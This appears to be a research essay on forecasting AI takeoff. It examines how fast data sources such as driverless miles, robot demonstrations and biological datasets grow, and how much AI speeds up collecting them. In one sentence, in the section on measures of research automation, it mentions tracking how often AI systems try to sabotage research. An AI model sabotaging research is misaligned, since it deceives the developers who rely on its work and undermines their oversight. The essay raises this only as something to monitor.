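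Comparing Waymo's figure for March 2026 with earlier totals shows how growth changed over the last year. The earlier totals come from EVMagz, Chowdhry (2026) in *Waymo*, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

| Up to the end of | Total driverless miles | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 31 million |
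| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 44 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 50 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 51 million |

Waymo's total mileage grew 2.8-fold in the year, doubling about every eight months, so Davidson's caveat doesn't hold here. But the number of miles Waymo added each quarter had almost stopped rising by mid-2026. If Waymo kept adding 51 million miles a quarter, the total would grow only about 75% in the next year and 43% in the year after that. The slowdown may be partly an artefact, because the total leaves out any driving outside five metropolitan areas.

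Waymo's total mileage grew fastest in the cities where the company had started most recently. In the same year, the total doubled in Phoenix, where Waymo had driven the most, and rose about fourfold in Los Angeles and 6.5-fold in Austin.

These miles aren't directly comparable with tokens, because most of them are uneventful and a developer learns little from another quiet trip down the same street. Waymo's crash rates imply that the 271 million miles included only about three crashes that caused a serious injury, so real examples of the most dangerous situations are still extremely scarce.

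### Robot demonstrations

There is no official count of robot demonstrations, and the published datasets come from different groups using different equipment. In 2024, researchers at 13 institutions released DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations, totaling 350 hours, that 50 people had taken a year to record. Later that year, the startup Physical Intelligence said it had trained a model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025, another startup, Generalist AI, reported having 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, meaning recordings of hands or grippers moving objects.

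The last two figures come from different companies, which may have different rules for what to count, so they don't show 27-fold growth in a year. Generalist AI used thousands of recording devices as well as robots, and an hour recorded with a handheld gripper may be less useful for training a robot than an hour of operating the robot itself. Companies also have a reason to announce the largest number they can defend.

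Generalist AI's own rate of collection is more informative. The company said it was adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 520,000 a year. At that rate, its collection of 270,000 hours would nearly triple in a year. So the caveat doesn't hold for robot demonstrations either, although the amount of data is still small. At 2,000 hours a year each, 135 full-time workers would work 270,000 hours in one year.

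### Biological measurements

Some biological datasets grow very slowly and others very fast. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive that supplied AlphaFold's training structures, passed 100,000 entries in 2014 and 200,000 in January 2023. It took almost nine years to double, growing about 8% a year. Tripling that rate would bring it to about 25%, just below the slow end of Davidson's range.

DNA sequence data has grown much faster. In *Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?* (2015), Stephens and colleagues found that the amount had been doubling about every seven months. Villalobos and colleagues cite the paper's forecast that sequencing would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. That forecast is very uncertain, since its upper end is 20 times its lower end. Counting bytes also overstates the amount of information, because any two people's genomes are almost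 identical and laboratories read each stretch of DNA many times.

Some of the growth in sequencing came from using up an existing stock, as it did with text. UK Biobank, a long-term health study, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and stored their blood. It released whole genomes for 200,000 of them in 2021 and for nearly all the rest in 2023. The number of genomes rose about 2.5-fold in two years, but it couldn't keep growing without new volunteers.

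Single-cell datasets have grown in sudden jumps. In February 2025, a group led by the company now called Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements of gene activity in 100 million cells exposed to about 1,100 drugs and other small molecules. However, the cells came from only 50 cancer cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep alive indefinitely), so the dataset is still small for studying how patients differ.

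### Growth from a low base

These differences partly reflect how long people have been collecting each kind of data. If someone collects the same amount every year, the total grows by 100% in the second year, 50% in the third and 2% in the fifty-first. A new collection can therefore grow quickly even if nobody is getting better at collecting, and an old one can grow slowly even if collecting is easy, because its total is already large.

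One reply to Davidson's caveat is that a small, neglected input can grow very quickly once people care about it. Messages to chatbots are an example. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Few messages contain useful corrections, but developers had almost none of this data before they released the product. User growth will have to slow as chatbots reach most people with internet access, although each person could still use them more.

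How long this growth can last depends on how much work it would require each year. To keep tripling the total every year, developers must soon triple the amount they *add* each year too. Starting from Generalist AI's 270,000 hours, and assuming each recorded hour takes one hour of work, the workforce would have to grow as follows.

| Year of tripling | Total at the end of the year | Full-time workers needed that year |
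|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 million hours | 270 |
| 3 | 7.3 million hours | 2,400 |
| 5 | 66 million hours | 22,000 |
| 8 | 1.8 billion hours | 590,000 |

Three years of this growth looks easy for a well-funded industry, and five looks possible. By the eighth year, recording would employ as many people as a very large company. Robot demonstrations start from such a low base that they could grow rapidly throughout a three-year takeoff, Davidson's median, even if AI did nothing to speed up the recording. In a ten-year takeoff, growth would have to slow before the end unless AI or better equipment reduced the work needed for each hour of recording.

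Driving data has less room to grow. To keep growing 2.8-fold a year for three more years, Waymo would have to drive about 4 billion miles in the third year, roughly 20 times its mid-2026 rate. It would need many more cars and depots, permission to operate in more places, and enough passengers to pay for the trips. A company that wanted only the data could record human drivers instead, though this wouldn't show how its own software behaves in traffic.

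The reply doesn't work for protein structures or the written web. Structural biologists have been adding to their archive since 1971, and billions of people already write online, so neglect doesn't explain why either is small. The reply also fails for measurements that take years to complete no matter how many people take part.

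## How much AI speeds up the work of collecting data

The recent growth in robot demonstrations and driverless miles came largely from adding people, cars and recording devices. To predict how much AI would add, a forecaster would want to know how much more data the same people and equipment collect with AI's help. Nobody seems to have measured this across a whole field. But there are useful reports on a few individual data projects, and researchers have studied AI's effect on programming in some detail, which can be used for comparison.

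AI can change the speed, cost and quality of data collection, sometimes improving one while worsening another. A program that labels photographs may be a thousand times as fast as a person but still produce a worse dataset if it often labels huskies as wolves.

### Programming and software research

The most careful evidence on speed comes from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced open-source programmers list 246 tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

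METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but neither result clearly differs from zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that programmers expected AI to shorten substantially.

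These figures are probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

Workers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an attractive dashboard for data they could have read from a table. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's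 own staff, who knew how badly programmers had overestimated AI in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates.

There is also a company-wide figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they did before 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, estimated what this means for the total output of a researcher with the formula

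U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in everything they produce. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8. The answer hardly changes if extra code is a poor substitute for other work. In that case researchers would spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made their coding even faster to produce an eightfold increase, and they would have more time left for everything else.

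However, AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Adjusting for this could reduce the gain to about twofold, and Kwa's central guess is 2.5-fold.

AI research also needs compute, so progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does. Kwa cites a suggestion that the overall speed of research grows with researchers' output to the power 0.55, so a 2.8-fold increase in output would make research about 1.8 times as fast. The gain is probably greatest for small experiments because, as Forethought's interviewees pointed out, they mainly require time to write the code.

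Anthropic judged in April 2026 that the acceleration in AI progress was "well short of" a doubling. It later concluded that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. So an eightfold increase in code probably meant less than a twofold increase in the pace of AI progress. Any similar figure for data, such as a tenfold rise in labelled examples, would need to be adjusted downward in the same way.

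### Chip design

Most of the documented savings in chip design are in single steps. In 2021 Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the parts of a chip. In under six hours it produced layouts that the researchers judged at least as good as ones that took engineers months. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for three generations of its AI chips, and that in the latest generation the system's layouts needed about 6% less wiring than the engineers' layouts.

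Other specialists dispute how much of this is due to AI. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested a version of the method in 2023 and found that older optimisation programs often did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped an important stage of training and used too little computing power.

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that redrawing the company's library of basic circuits for a new manufacturing process used to take about ten people most of a year. He said an AI program running for a few days on a few chips could redraw 92% of the circuits without breaking the manufacturer's rules. That would save most of the labour if all the circuits were equally difficult, but the 8% left for engineers are probably the hardest.

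In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. It found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to include the change in a future chip. It also made one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened the whole training process by 1%, evidently because that calculation was a small part of the total.

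These reports show only that AI can do some design work very quickly, not how much sooner a better chip reached customers.

### Labelling and filtering text

To filter web text, someone has to decide what counts as good, rate a sample of pages, train a program to imitate the ratings, run it on every page and check the result. AI now does nearly all of this work except deciding what counts as good and checking the result.

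In work published in 2024, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used a large language model to rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. At a minute a page, one person working full time would need almost four years to do this. The team then trained a much smaller model on the ratings and used it to filter 15 trillion tokens of web text down to 1.3 trillion. Running the smaller model took the equivalent of about 6,000 hours on a single chip. On a test of general knowledge, models trained on the filtered text matched models trained on about ten times as much text from older collections.

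Developers now use AI judges at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Calculating how much AI sped up this work would be almost meaningless, because nobody would have hired people to read billions of web pages.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost per label. But using a model this way works only for labelling tasks it can already do accurately enough.

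AI can still reduce the number of labels that experts have to provide. In August 2025, Google researchers described a way to do this when training a model to identify advertisements that break the rules. A language model first labels a large collection of advertisements. A program then finds pairs that are very similar but received different labels, which show where the model has trouble telling the two categories apart, and sends them to human experts, who label each one. After training on fewer than 500 expert labels, the larger of the two models tested agreed with experts 55% to 65% better than it did after training on 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The smaller model improved much less.

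This is a very large effect, bigger than any METR measured for programming. However, most of it comes from choosing among pages that people had already written, which raises the quality of the data developers use without adding to the stock of human text.

### Building graded tasks

Building a practice task for a programming model is mostly programming. Someone chooses a piece of software, gets it running, creates a problem for the model to fix, writes tests to determine whether a fix is correct, and checks that the task is fair.

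AI may help more with building reinforcement-learning environments than with most other programming. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading AI company who was using its internal tools to generate around a thousand of these environments, far more than he could have made himself. They don't report how long this took or how many of the environments were useful.

Two academic projects allow a rough comparison. SWE-Gym, released in late 2024, took about 200 hours of human work to collect 2,438 tasks from the histories of 11 software projects. For SWE-smith, released in 2025, another team had an AI agent install 128 projects, then used language models and simpler programs to insert bugs into them. Each bug that made one of a project's existing tests fail became a task. This produced about 50,000 tasks for roughly $1,400 in AI costs, and people spent a few minutes on each project.

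That is about 12 tasks per hour of human work for SWE-Gym, and thousands for SWE-smith. But programmers had encountered the problems in SWE-Gym in their own work, while many of those in SWE-smith are artificial. The SWE-smith method also depends on tests people had already written for their own projects, so it wouldn't work for software without good tests, let alone for legal advice.

Checking the quality of tasks can take longer than generating them. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a popular test that researchers had assembled automatically from real projects. Based on these reviews, OpenAI rejected 68% of the tasks, mostly because the instructions were too vague or the tests could fail a correct solution. AI can do some of this reviewing, but a model may miss the same flaws that another model introduced. A thousand new AI-generated environments could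 therefore include far fewer that are good enough to use.

### Collecting robot demonstrations

To record a robot demonstration, someone has to choose a task, arrange the objects, steer the robot, put everything back and throw out failed attempts. AI can easily choose the task, and it can describe and sort the recordings afterwards. The difficult part is controlling the robot well enough that nobody has to steer it.

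In January 2024, Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system that uses AI models to help robots collect data. One model generated descriptions of the scene in a robot's camera view, and another generated tasks involving the objects there and filtered out unsafe or impossible ones. Over seven months, with up to 20 robots working at once, the system recorded 77,000 attempts at 6,650 different tasks. One person could supervise three to five robots.

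With AutoRT, one person could supervise four robots instead of steering one, but a smaller share of attempts succeeded. Simple control programs made most of the attempts and succeeded about 21% of the time, while people steering the robots succeeded about 82% of the time. If every attempt took equally long, a worker would get about as many successful demonstrations from supervising four robots (0.84 in the time of one attempt) as from steering one (0.82), and the laboratory would need four times as many robots. AutoRT did produce more varied data, and robots can learn something from failures.

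In the same calculation, if robots succeeded 60% of the time on their own, the supervisor would get 2.4 successes instead of 0.84. Better control makes data collection faster, and the extra data may improve control further. At first, though, the robots mostly succeed at tasks they have already learned, so people would still have to demonstrate new ones.

So far, better equipment may have helped at least as much as AI. Chi and colleagues tested a handheld gripper with a camera in 2024 and found that people could record demonstrations with it about three times as fast as by steering a robot remotely. The gripper saves time because a person can do the task directly, such as picking up a cup and putting it down.

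The largest reported speedups come from simulation. In March 2025, Nvidia said it had generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, which it considered equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, a speedup of about 590 times. Adding them to real data improved a robot model's performance by 40% over using the real data alone, which is substantial but far smaller than the speedup.

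### Running laboratory experiments

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, have published an unusually detailed account of AI collecting physical data. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Researchers usually break open bacteria, collect the protein-making machinery inside them, and add DNA, sugars, salts and other ingredients. Small changes to the mixture can greatly affect how much protein it makes.

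In each round, GPT-5 designed mixtures for plastic plates with 384 wells, and a program checked that the laboratory could make them. Robots then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the test protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory ran more than 580 plates, tested 36,000 mixtures and produced almost 150,000 measurements. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed over the six rounds had basic errors.

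People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When wells with the same mixture gave very different results, they tested by hand which solutions were forming solids and changed the recipes. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, although most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale. Halfway through, they also changed the DNA and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), that the work needed experienced operators.

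The cost of the protein fell from $698 a gram, the previous best result, to $422, and each litre of mixture produced 27% more protein. GPT-5's contribution to this is hard to determine. The published figures imply that a litre of the mixture became about $390 cheaper, roughly $330 of which came from using less extract and DNA, the most expensive ingredients. But the standard procedure put the same amounts of both into every mixture, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen them. Its choice of the other ingredients may have made those smaller amounts sufficient, and probably contributed to the higher yield.

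There is also no comparison showing how much GPT-5 sped up the search, because nobody gave human scientists or an ordinary optimisation program the same robots and the same six months. OpenAI estimates that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, but that difference is mainly due to the robots.

The timing gives some reason to hope that AI can speed up laboratory work. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, while a plate usually spent only 20 hours in the incubator, so waiting for the chemistry was a small part of each round. Most of the time must have gone into things like preparing materials, running many plates on a limited number of machines and improving the procedure, all of which more automation could shorten. A study that has to follow patients for five years can't be shortened this way.

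Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables, such as chemicals and plastic plates, account for most of the cost of experiments in automated laboratories, so savings on staff would be limited. AI could help more by finding cheaper materials. One of Ginkgo's founders, quoted by SynBioBeta, expects cheaper reagents to allow more data for the same money. For example, if materials made up 80% of an experiment's cost and became 40% cheaper, the same budget would pay for about 47% more experiments.

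The result may not apply widely. GPT-5 optimised the mixture for one protein, which is exceptionally easy to measure because it glows. When the team tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

### Is the effect smaller for data?

| Work | What AI does | What people still do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
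| Software research | Writes most of the code | Set direction and judge results | About 2 to 3 times the output per researcher, by Kwa's estimate |
| Filtering web text | Rates and sorts pages | Define quality and check samples | Work on a scale that people could not attempt |
| Building programming tasks | Installs software and inserts bugs | Check fairness, write the original tests | Thousands of tasks per hour of human work |
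| Collecting robot demonstrations | Suggests tasks, makes some attempts | Steer, supervise and reset | Little or no gain in successes per worker in AutoRT |
| Testing protein mixtures | Designs and analyses experiments | Prepare materials, write robot instructions | 36,000 mixtures in six months, with no comparison group |

This evidence doesn't support the general claim that AI helps less with data. AI seems to help with filtering text and building programming tasks at least as much as with software research, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. The claim seems more plausible for data from the physical world, but the evidence is thin. AutoRT used control programs now nearly three years old, and Ginkgo's laboratory had already automated most of the physical work before GPT-5 was introduced.

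Physical data collection also varies widely. Ginkgo could run hundreds of experiments side by side in tiny wells and get results the next day. Collecting robot data requires a separate machine for every attempt, and the result depends on how skilfully the robot is controlled. These differences probably affect how much AI helps more than whether the data comes from a computer or a laboratory. Expert demonstrations in law or medicine, for example, happen largely on computers, but AI can't yet replace the expert whose judgement the developer wants to record.

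Even for physical data, it isn't clear that AI helps less than it does with chips. The published savings in chip design are for the stages done on a computer. If we compared only the equivalent stages of laboratory work, such as designing plates and analysing results, GPT-5 would also look very good.

### From single tasks to yearly growth

Forecasting takeoff requires estimates of how fast each input grows from year to year, but studies of AI tools usually measure how much more someone produces with a tool than without it at a particular time.

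Suppose AI triples the amount of data that a laboratory collects with the same staff and machines. If the improvement arrives over three years, it adds about 44% a year to the growth of the laboratory's output. After that, the laboratory still collects three times as much data as before, but AI adds nothing more to growth unless it keeps improving or takes over more of the work. A one-off gain could still matter greatly in a short takeoff.

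Repeated measurements would show whether the gains continue. Anthropic has such a series for code. According to Kwa, output per contributor was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so quarterly growth slowed from 2.3-fold to 1.4-fold. None of the data projects has published a similar series. Ginkgo's experiment covers a single six-month period, during which the team also changed the model's tools, the materials and the information the model received, so even the improvement between rounds can't be attributed to better AI alone.

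Saving time on one task may also not increase the total amount of data collected. If GPT-5 designs a plate in minutes but the robots are busy until Thursday, faster design produces no extra data that week. Managers may respond by buying more robots, and a study of the design step would miss the growth in data that AI led to. They may instead keep output the same and spend less on staff.

### Proposed measures of research automation

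Several groups have proposed ways to track how far AI has automated AI research, and these could supply the missing series. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 measures. Some test AI on research tasks or compare it with people and mixed teams. Others would record how researchers spend their time, how many of them a company employs, how it divides its compute and which actions it lets AI take without approval. Several concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research.

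None of the 14 treats data gathering as a separate activity. Chan and colleagues include collecting datasets in their description of AI research, as part of designing experiments. But their suggested categories for tracking researchers' time cover coding, meetings and reading papers, not finding, buying or checking data. Their measure of compute efficiency would capture the benefit of better data, but wouldn't separate it from the benefit of better algorithms.

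One of the measures, compute as a share of research spending, could mislead someone interested in data. The reasoning behind it is that the share should rise as AI replaces people. If a company spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on staff, the share is 80%. If it then also pays experts $250 million for demonstrations, the share falls to 64%. The company would look less automated, even though it had only started buying more data.

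One proposal that Toner and colleagues collected at a workshop in July 2025 is for companies to report how they divide their research spending, with data collection and synthetic data as separate categories. Another is to assess how well automated data collection works, because AI that can do AI research may still lack the data to be useful in other fields. Their list of possible tests includes data gathering under "conducting experiments", an area where they found few existing tests.

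Spending figures alone can't show how much AI speeds up data collection, because spending also rises when data becomes more expensive. It would be better to track one kind of data for several years, recording how many usable examples a project gets per hour of human work, the total cost of each example, and how long the project takes. The hard part would be deciding which examples count as usable. For training data, the surest test is to train one model with the new examples and another without them, but this is too expensive to do for every batch.
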